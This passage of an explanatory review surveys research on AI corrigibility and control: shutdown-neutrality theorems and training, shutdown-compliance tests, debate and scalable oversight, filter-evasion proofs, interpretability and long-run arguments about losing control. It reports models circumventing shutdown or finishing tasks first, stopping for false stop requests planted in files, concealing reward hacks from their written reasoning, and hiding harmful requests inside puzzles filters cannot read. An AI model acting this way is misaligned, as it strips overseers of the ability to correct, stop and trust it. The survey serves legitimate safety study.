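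The second theorem limits how often an agent can have no preference about shutdown. It keeps the first and fifth assumptions and adds completeness, which means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts can have a short or a long run, finds between 0 and 5 facts in either, and prefers more to fewer. That makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

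The third theorem drops the assumption that the agent gives up nothing by tampering. It keeps completeness and the two assumptions used with it, and adds that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when a button press shuts it down. The more patient such an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a later shutdown. For example, if it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will give up the 50 to avert a shutdown at the second step and discover the 101. Impatient agents are safer but useless for long projects.

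The weakest assumption is probably that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent that cares about people's wishes can likewise prefer to keep running until someone tells it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game.

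Thornley answers that people could train an aversion to tampering but couldn't be sure it was general or strong enough. An agent that learned not to block the shutdown button in training might still build a decoy button, get another agent to block the real one, or talk people out of pressing it. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of doing everything people want without being indifferent to a catastrophe they have begged it to prevent. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but would never eat him. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers from the theorems that corrigibility is unattainable. It doesn't help someone who needs assurance about a particular artificial agent, because people have thousands of years of experience with dogs and nothing comparable with such agents.

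### Gaps in preferences

Thornley himself would give up completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or ranks them exactly equal. Someone torn between two cities may stay torn when the rent in one of them falls slightly, which shows that she has a gap in her preferences and doesn't rank the cities exactly equal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with such a gap between any two runs of different lengths. They would prefer four facts to three in runs of the same length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one, whatever either contains. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions change the chances of an earlier or later shutdown, so it would not give up anything to resist being shut down.

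To train an agent to choose at random how long a game lasts, experimenters have it play the same game several times and reduce its reward when it repeats a length. Its best policy is then to vary the length at random and play well at every length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first did this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using simple agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. They scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when it chooses every length equally often, and usefulness, which is the share of coins it collects out of those available in a game of the chosen length. The agents learned to do well on both.

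Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the experiment with neural networks that had to handle new grids, and with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to their summary, the networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm, and the language models came close to the maximum. The language models then faced an unfamiliar kind of choice, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The average probability that they would do so fell from 0.62 before the training to 0.30 afterwards for Qwen, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. Before the training, influencing shutdown was Qwen's most likely choice on 59% of the prompts and Llama's on 53%. Afterwards the figures were 1% and 0%.

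These results are encouraging because the effect carried over to a situation outside the training. But a model that still gives something up to influence its shutdown 23% or 30% of the time is far from neutral, and neither model could outwit its operators. The usefulness score also leaves out a loss that Thorstad points out. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one ten. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects ten, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. Both score 100% for usefulness, because each collects everything available in the time it has. Thorstad notes that this loss has no upper limit, since the designer of the game can always add more coins to the long version.

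### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins by showing that no single reward function makes an agent corrigible in all worlds that contain three things: an off switch, an action that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with much larger ones, and disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores as good.

His alternative gives the agent five goals in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. He keeps the list short partly because of a separate result of his on how costly it is for people and machines to agree about many objectives. The agent maximises a weighted sum

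*α*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + *α*<sub>3</sub>*U*<sub>3</sub> + *α*<sub>4</sub>*U*<sub>4</sub> + *α*<sub>5</sub>*U*<sub>5</sub>,

with weights so far apart that no success at the task can make up for acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible. In a one-step version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells no lies. Unlike Hadfield-Menell's robot, this agent waits however confident it is and however poor its overseer's judgement. If it learns the five goals imperfectly, its chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to its errors.

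This shows that such an agent can exist within a model. The weighted sum is still a single number, so the agent avoids the impossibility result largely because the one-step game has no action that rewrites the agent's rewards. Nayebi assumes that designers can hard-wire the five goals. The agent could still mislead its overseer by choosing which true statements to make, since the third goal penalises only false ones. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. To show that people benefit, he has to assume that the overseer switches the agent off whenever she should expect its action to do more harm than stopping would.

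His theorem about agents that act over many steps is much weaker than the one-step result. Let *γ* be the value the agent puts on a reward one step away, as a fraction of the same reward now. For the proof to work, a violation must cost more than the agent could ever gain from it later, so each safety margin has to exceed

2*M* × *γ* / (1 − *γ*),

where *M* is the largest total the five goals can contribute in one step. But the smallest margin is less than *α*<sub>4</sub>, while *M* is more than four times *α*<sub>4</sub>. The condition can therefore hold only if *γ* is below 1/9. An agent that values the next step at less than a ninth of the present one is just the kind of impatient agent that Thornley's third theorem already suggested would be safe and not very useful. Over ten steps, the bound on the chance of failure is also more than 400 million times the ratio of the agent's errors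 to its safety margins, so it says nothing unless those errors are minute.

Nayebi also asks whether people could check an agent that hackers may have altered. No procedure can tell, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, for the same reason that none can sort all programs into harmful and harmless. Nayebi argues that an efficient randomised check is possible over a fixed number of steps. Sampling an agent's behaviour can show that violations are rare over that period, but a violation with a one-in-a-trillion chance would almost never appear in the sample.

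*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) gives another existence proof. Holtman adds a safety layer to a utility maximiser of any level of ability and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In hostile universes, something may be strong enough to break the layer.

### From models to trained networks

The impossibility results rule out particular kinds of agent, but none shows that every capable agent must resist correction. Soares and colleagues rule out agents that combine two utility functions in certain ways, Thornley rules out agents that meet his conditions, and Nayebi rules out agents that maximise one ordinary reward in every world of a certain type. The constructions show that corrigible agents can exist on paper, where an agent pursues exactly the goals its designer writes down.

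Developers train neural networks rather than writing goals into them like that. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well, and several different sets of motives might have produced the same scores. Nayebi suggests ways to measure his five goals in a language model, such as using the probability that it ends its output as a signal of deference. But he says the measures of honesty and impact have worked only over conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that agents working for hours will need richer data.

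In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. They then put it in a situation where it can reach only states it never met in training. For any reward function that favours shutting down there, swapping two of its rewards gives an equally likely one that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. If there are many ways to stay on, most of the possible reward functions favour doing so.

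Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. If a model has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, it is also very unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. Modern networks generalise in this way, so the theorem is a poor guide to how often they will resist shutdown, though it shows that good behaviour in training doesn't logically guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Christiano has argued that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility self-correcting, so that a roughly corrigible agent would become more corrigible over time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews this argument and the opposite worry, that training may produce agents that resist changes to their goals, and finds no result that decides between them.

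### Do current models stop when told to?

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Much of the original resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions.

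The most recent large test deals with part of that ambiguity. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and observed what each of seven models did next. The 150 recorded tasks came from two benchmarks and from real programmers' sessions. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in every task, which made 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

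The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on the two benchmarks and in 1.4% of cases in the programmers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one benchmark. Several models stayed below 1% throughout, but none complied every time. In the programmers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' outputs gave finishing the task first as the reason, which is a mild form of the coffee robot's reasoning, though a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

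These tests measure whether a model stops when asked, which is only the first thing Soares and colleagues wanted. The models had no chance to disable a switch or deceive an overseer over several weeks. A refusal does limited harm today because operators can usually end the program from outside. They can do this with MuZero, a game-playing program that, according to Thornley, does not represent the possibility of being shut down. Refusal rates will matter much more for agents that can copy themselves to other machines.

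An agent that stops for everyone is also a problem, because anyone who can get a message in front of it can control it. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, hiding false stop requests in files the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ignored only 4% of the genuine requests on the same benchmark, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones. Qwen stopped for none of the false requests, but it had also ignored nearly half of the genuine ones.

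## Can people check the work of a system that knows more than they do?

A system that stops when told to is only as safe as its overseer's judgement, because the overseer has to notice that something is wrong before she can tell it to stop. This gets harder as the system's work moves beyond what she understands. Rudnick's argument against control depended on a strong version of this worry, that only an equal or superior mind can limit another. The usual reply is that checking can be much easier than doing. Someone who needs an hour to solve a sudoku can check the finished grid in a minute, and a small program can verify a proof that no person could have found.

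The reply works best where a quick test exists. If an AI system proposes a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals, the health minister has no such test, and she may miss the plan's worst flaw even after the system has explained every page. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help weaker judges supervise more capable systems in cases like this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early result. People who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and also better than they did without it. So people can benefit from an adviser that makes mistakes, though an adviser that sets out to mislead them is a harder case.

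### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed setting a second AI against the first. The two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which said the most true and useful things. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues hope that, after enough training, honesty becomes the best way to win. This depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can establish whether it holds in a given setting.

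A board game shows why a short debate might settle a very large question. Suppose a game lasts 60 moves with 30 options at each, and someone wants to know whether the first player can force a win. The full game tree contains 30<sup>60</sup> possible games, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, too many for anyone to inspect. But a judge can have two strong agents play each other and see who wins. She needs to know only the rules and follow 60 moves. The result is good evidence as long as both agents play well, but if the one with the winning position blunders, she will draw the wrong conclusion.

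The same method works for claims that are not about games. Suppose an agent called Alice says there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many of them are below 500. Whatever she answers, she must be wrong about at least one half of the range, and Bob says which. She then has to split her count for that half in the same way, and so on. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For numbers up to a trillion, about 40 rounds are enough.

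Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They replace the human judge with a program *H* that works quickly, which here means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Without any debaters, *H* can answer only the questions in a class called P. If one agent supplies evidence and *H* checks it, the pair can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With two agents, Alice wins a debate about question *q* if she has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y*:

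∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further round of debate adds another condition of the form "there is a statement" or "for every reply". If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out perfect play in any game with a reasonable limit on its number of turns.

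The theorem shows that a judge can reliably settle some questions too hard for her to answer alone. But it assumes that she makes no mistakes and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. The debaters also must not be able to fake the facts they show her. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

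Their one experiment satisfied the last condition by design. The judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and two agents took turns revealing pixels to support rival answers. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The result is therefore relevant to an adviser who manipulates its overseer by selecting among true facts, because each agent could reveal what its opponent left out, but it is much weaker evidence about outright lies.

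### When the honest side cannot find the flaw

The original theory of debate has a serious weakness because it assumes unlimited computing power. An honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and one that needs 2<sup>100</sup> steps to make its case will lose to a liar who needs a hundred. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side always succeeds with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their protocols also work for systems that behave partly at random, whereas the original simulation method worked only for deterministic ones.

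A liar can still exploit the way a debate divides a problem into parts. Suppose *N* is the product of two huge prime numbers that nobody knows. Alice claims that *N* is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can show with a quick test that *N* is not prime, so he knows that one of the thousand claims is false. Neither he nor Alice knows which one, because finding out would require factoring *N*, which is impractical for numbers of that size. If the rules require Bob to name the false claim, he loses even though he is right that *N* is not prime.

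This is the obfuscated arguments problem. The same three researchers try to reduce it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice gains only if she can show where his estimates are wrong. In the example, he might put each claim at 99.9%. Alice can't show where those estimates are wrong, because the false claim looks the same to her as the true ones. But if the claims were independent, the chance that all thousand are true would be about 37%, so her argument is no longer persuasive.

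The same rule can count against honest arguments, since a true conclusion that rests on a thousand near-certain steps would look as doubtful as Alice's. The guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning roughly that the conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates for its parts are slightly off. Under that assumption, an honest debater needs about as much computing power as its opponent. Some long mathematical proofs aren't stable, because a single false step can invalidate them, but a proof checker can check those. It is less clear how many arguments about hospitals are stable.

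These theories still assume that the judge does her small part correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption and requires whoever applies the method to specify how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge carries out the check incorrectly. If a false claim survives each round a quarter of the time, counting the judge's mistakes, it survives ten independent rounds about once in a million. But people's mistakes are often not independent, since a judge who misunderstands what a death rate is will misunderstand it in all ten rounds.

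Theorems about perfect players don't show that training with a sound protocol will produce an honest system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. To argue that debate training makes this agent safe, the company would need to show that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the agent won't become much less honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The last condition matters most for control, because a company can repeat a suspicious experiment but can't undo a decision that lets an agent copy itself to outside computers.

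### How often the overseer wins

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard" that oversees and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. From the results they gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo is the system used for chess players. If the Houdini is rated *E<sub>H</sub>* and the Guard *E<sub>G</sub>*, the Guard wins with probability

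1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E<sub>H</sub>* − *E<sub>G</sub>*)/400</sup>),

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted lines that relate each model's general rating to its rating in each role, and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead of its first overseer in general ability.

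| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help identify the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that a model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate of the four games, but at 51.7% it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other three games. The effect of general ability is more encouraging. On the main set of questions, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, so a better judge does better even against a very persuasive debater. On another set, neither role improved much.

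In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained much more from extra ability than the Guards did. This was because stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a flaw that worked, not because they were better at hiding it. Even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards.

The estimates already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, each point of general ability adds one point in either role, and the system to be checked is 1,000 points ahead in general ability. If the Guard checks that system directly, it is 600 points behind and wins 3% of the time. With five steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chance that all five win is 25%.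 This is a large improvement, but a 75% chance of failure is still far from the standards Engels and colleagues mention for other technologies, such as less than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft.

The table assumes that the fitted lines continue, that no model reaches a level at which more ability stops helping, and that the steps are independent. Nobody has tested these assumptions. In reality, a model that slips past one Guard would become the next Guard, so one failure could cause others. The Houdinis also deceived only because they were instructed to, and escaping in a story is a different skill from escaping from a computer. The table's numbers are therefore not the chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues hope that their method could estimate that chance if applied to more realistic tests, but so far it mainly shows that the design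 of the game strongly affects the results.

### Newer tests with people and weaker models

Most people who use AI today hear from only one model, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews earlier experiments and reports that when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges are less accurate than they are under debate, where an opponent argues the other side. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

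*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Across five experiments with 507 people, debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%, which left the judges wrong about 42% of the time. People who were very confident afterwards were also more often right. The paper also says that the benefit carries over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave a *p*-value of 1.0, so the data do not support this claim. In more than 40 further experiments, weaker AI models that served as judges did not correct themselves as people did.

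This last result is bad news for nested oversight, which needs AI judges because people don't have time to judge everything. It isn't conclusive, because *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit in a different task, where the weaker judge scores a proposed answer during training after a critic has commented on it. Judging a single answer with a critic's help may well be easier than changing one's mind about a scientific discovery.

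Other researchers doubt that argument is the right format. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) varies the style of reasoning in debates while keeping each speaker's evidence and conclusion fixed. If the style sways judges, training will reward debaters for something other than the facts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two expert models that disagree should look for the truth together instead of defending fixed positions. This might well produce better answers if the experts are honest, but if both are dishonest, neither has a reason to tell the judge. Ordinary debate has a milder form of this weakness, because two advanced agents might agree to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues leave this possibility out of their experiments.

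### Lower bounds on agreement and filtering

Two results set limits that better debaters cannot remove. One is Nayebi's theorem on the cost of agreement, which was part of his reason for giving his corrigible agent only five goals. Suppose *N* agents, some human and some artificial, want to agree about *M* objectives to within a margin *ε*. Nayebi proves that in some cases they must exchange a number of bits of information that grows at least in proportion to

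*M* × *N*<sup>2</sup> × log(1/*ε*),

however intelligent they are. Twice as many objectives cost twice as much, and twice as many agents cost four times as much. For one person, one machine and five objectives, *M* × *N*<sup>2</sup> is only 20. For eight billion people and a thousand objectives, it is about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

Nayebi concludes from a theorem that nobody can give a machine all human values and that people have to choose which objectives matter most. This seems right about values, but the theorem is a weak argument against oversight. It describes the worst case, and the work required grows much more slowly than the exponential growth that usually makes a problem hopeless. Overseers also don't need to agree with a machine about everything to see that it has falsified an experiment. A related finding by Nayebi is more troubling for them. When the number of possible situations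 is very large, any sample small enough to check will miss rare disasters, so overseers should concentrate their checks on the situations where a mistake would be worst.

The other result concerns filters, programs that inspect what goes into a model or comes out of it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish this puzzle from a harmless one. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is intractable.

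Within its assumptions, the theorem confirms a precise version of the claim about lesser minds, since a filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle too. But it proves only that filtering can fail for some models, and a cautious filter can still refuse every request it can't read, as a gatekeeper can with doubtful programs. Debate avoids part of the difficulty because a second model as strong as the first could solve the puzzle and show the judge the answer, if doing so served its goals.

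### Reading the system instead of its answers

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters that don't look inside a model will not be enough to make it safe. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, which could give the overseer an easier question to answer. An overseer who can't follow a model's plan might still detect that the model intends to deceive her, just as a patient who can't check her surgeon's diagnosis might still find out that he has taken a bribe.

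*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that translates a network's internal activity into ordinary language. It uses two copies of a language model, trained together. The first describes the activity in writing, and the second has to rebuild the activity from the description alone. If the second succeeds, the description must contain most of the information in the activity. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. However, the training doesn't directly reward accurate or readable descriptions, and the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

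Nobody has come close to fully interpreting a large model. Over the year to December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from that goal and towards more immediate problems (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Tools that translate internal activity already help Anthropic monitor models in use, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, thinks interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026).

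Overseers have so far relied more on the simpler method of reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Lindsey expects the written reasoning to become less useful as models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

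Developers can also spoil this evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty on "reward hacks", ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

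In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The model had learned to keep taking the shortcuts without mentioning them. Tools that read a model's internal activity could fail in the same way if developers trained models to pass their checks. An overseer who finds a plan to cheat therefore has to correct the cheating without penalizing the model for writing the plan down.

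## Can control last as AI systems get faster, multiply and build their successors?

An overseer who catches an AI system cheating this year will have to do it again next year, probably with systems that are faster, more numerous, and in some cases designed by earlier systems. Several writers argue that people are bound to lose control eventually, even if they have it at first.

### The perpetual safety machine

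Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. In their version, slightly rearranged, his argument runs:

1. AI systems will keep improving and learning, and will eventually rewrite themselves. All this time they will be dealing with a changing world and with malicious people.
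2. Guaranteeing their safety for ever would mean writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
3. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
4. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that can store parts of its code somewhere else.
5. A failure that ends humanity leaves no second chance.
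6. So nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and in the long run the control problem is effectively unsolvable.

The comparison with perpetual motion adds little, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines of every design, and physicists know of no similar law about safety. Step 2 also requires too much, since most bugs are not fatal. A safe system needs to be free only of fatal bugs, and a guard outside the system can sometimes block the effects of a bug that nobody has found. Step 4 is a better point, because verifying a program's code achieves little if the program can fetch new instructions from a remote server.

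Step 6 follows only if a solution must provide a guarantee. But a similar argument is a problem for anyone who would accept a bound on the risk, because even a tiny risk will probably cause a failure if people take it often enough.

### When small risks add up to certainty

Let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the chance that people lose control for good in year *t*, given that they have kept it until then. The chance that they keep it for *T* years is

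(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *p<sub>T</sub>*).

If the risk of failure is 1% every year, the chance of no failure in 100 years is about 37%, and it shrinks towards zero over longer periods. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2%, so the chance of failure stays near 2% however long the period. As long as no single year is certain to bring failure, "control must eventually fail" is true only if the yearly risks add up without limit.

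A falling risk isn't always enough, as the middle row of this table shows.

| Yearly risk | Chance of failure in 100 years | Chance of failure in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 5% | 13% |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, people are certain to lose control eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the chance of failure reaches 50% only after about 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> years, long after the Sun has burned out. So a proof that control must eventually fail might be correct but have no practical importance.

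Faster AI systems make it harder to keep the total risk low. If the rate at which they rewrite themselves doubles each year, the risk per rewrite has to fall by three quarters each year for the yearly risk to halve. Owners could freeze a design that works, but that wouldn't stop rivals from rewriting theirs.

Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun disagree, roughly, about whether the risk will fall. On the same podcast, LeCun predicted that everyone would have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them, and that it would block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to stay ahead. Koçak and colleagues find that the two agree about the current state of the technology and both consider extinction unacceptable, but differ on how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could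 recover from its failures. Spam filters improved because people survived the spam and could learn from it. The defense LeCun predicts should therefore work well against attacks that do limited damage, but it is less reassuring about an attack that nobody survives.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, treats control as continuing work, defined as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. It also proposes monitoring the wider population of AI systems and studying how to make society more resilient. Several layers of defence can make the risk low in any one year. For the risk to keep falling, people also have to learn from what each layer catches, and do so faster than the systems become harder to control.

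By Yudkowsky's standard, a proof that control is impossible would have to show that, for every design, the risk of its aims changing adds up to too much over many rewrites, or that people could never know that it doesn't. Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show this, because bugs in past software can't establish a minimum risk for every future design. Yudkowsky hasn't claimed to have such a proof either, although he became much gloomier. In a 2022 passage quoted in *The Control Problem*, he says people are not on course to solve the problem "on the first critical try", but that he is not claiming it is impossible in principle.

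### Would an AI build a successor it could not control?

A more powerful successor could endanger both people and the AI that built it. The economist Joshua Gans models this idea mathematically in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He starts from Bostrom's story of an AI that turns first the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips.

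His model is a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything that a weaker agent owns. The paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. He then reasons:

1. The specialist would want power, not paperclips, and would become stronger than the AI that switched it on.
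2. It would use everything it seized to gain more power, and would take the paperclip AI's resources too.
3. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, whereas without the specialist it could make some.
4. So it never switches the specialist on.

The paperclip AI does switch on AIs that research better ways of making paperclips, because they have no power to rob it. These research AIs leave the specialist off for the same reason the paperclip AI does. The paperclip AI therefore stays too weak to seize anything and has to trade for its materials, so Gans concludes that its existence cannot make people worse off.

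Gans points out his argument's main weakness himself. An AI that can improve itself and still keep its original goal faces no threat from an independent successor, so the paperclip disaster becomes possible again. He also considers whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes, but argues that the specialist could never be sure it had finished and would keep gathering power in case it needed more.

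The result also depends on the paperclip AI being almost sure to lose. Suppose it can make 10 paperclips by trading, 1,000 if it switches on a specialist that stays loyal, and none if the specialist turns on it. Switching on the specialist produces more paperclips on average whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%. Gans's economy contains only one AI at the start. If there were several, one that held back might lose everything to a rival's specialist. AI companies are in a similar position today, and many of their leaders know about the control problem but are building more powerful systems anyway.

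The model is still a good reply to anyone who believes both that nobody can control a smarter successor and that AI systems will keep building them. If nobody can control a smarter successor, a far-sighted AI has a reason not to build one. If an AI finds a reliable way to pass on its goals, the control problem has a solution, though people may be too slow or too ignorant to use it.

### The slow chief executive

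*Control Inversion* gives three reasons to expect people to lose control. They would be competing with something faster and more capable than themselves. Rivalry between developers would encourage them to delegate more and more to AI. And even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be too fast and complex for people to control meaningfully. This third reason would apply even if no person or AI system aimed for people to lose control.

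Aguirre illustrates it with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her company. If she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, tells the story, her staff mean well, but they find bureaucratic ways to work around her because they can't keep waiting for her decisions. The argument can be set out like this:

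1. A superintelligence works much faster than people do, and on many more things at once.
2. People control it only if they can understand what it is doing and correct it in time.
3. If it waits for people, it loses most of its speed. If it doesn't wait, it makes most of the decisions itself.
4. Owners who compete with each other will not make it wait.
5. So people will not keep control, even of a system that is trying to obey them.

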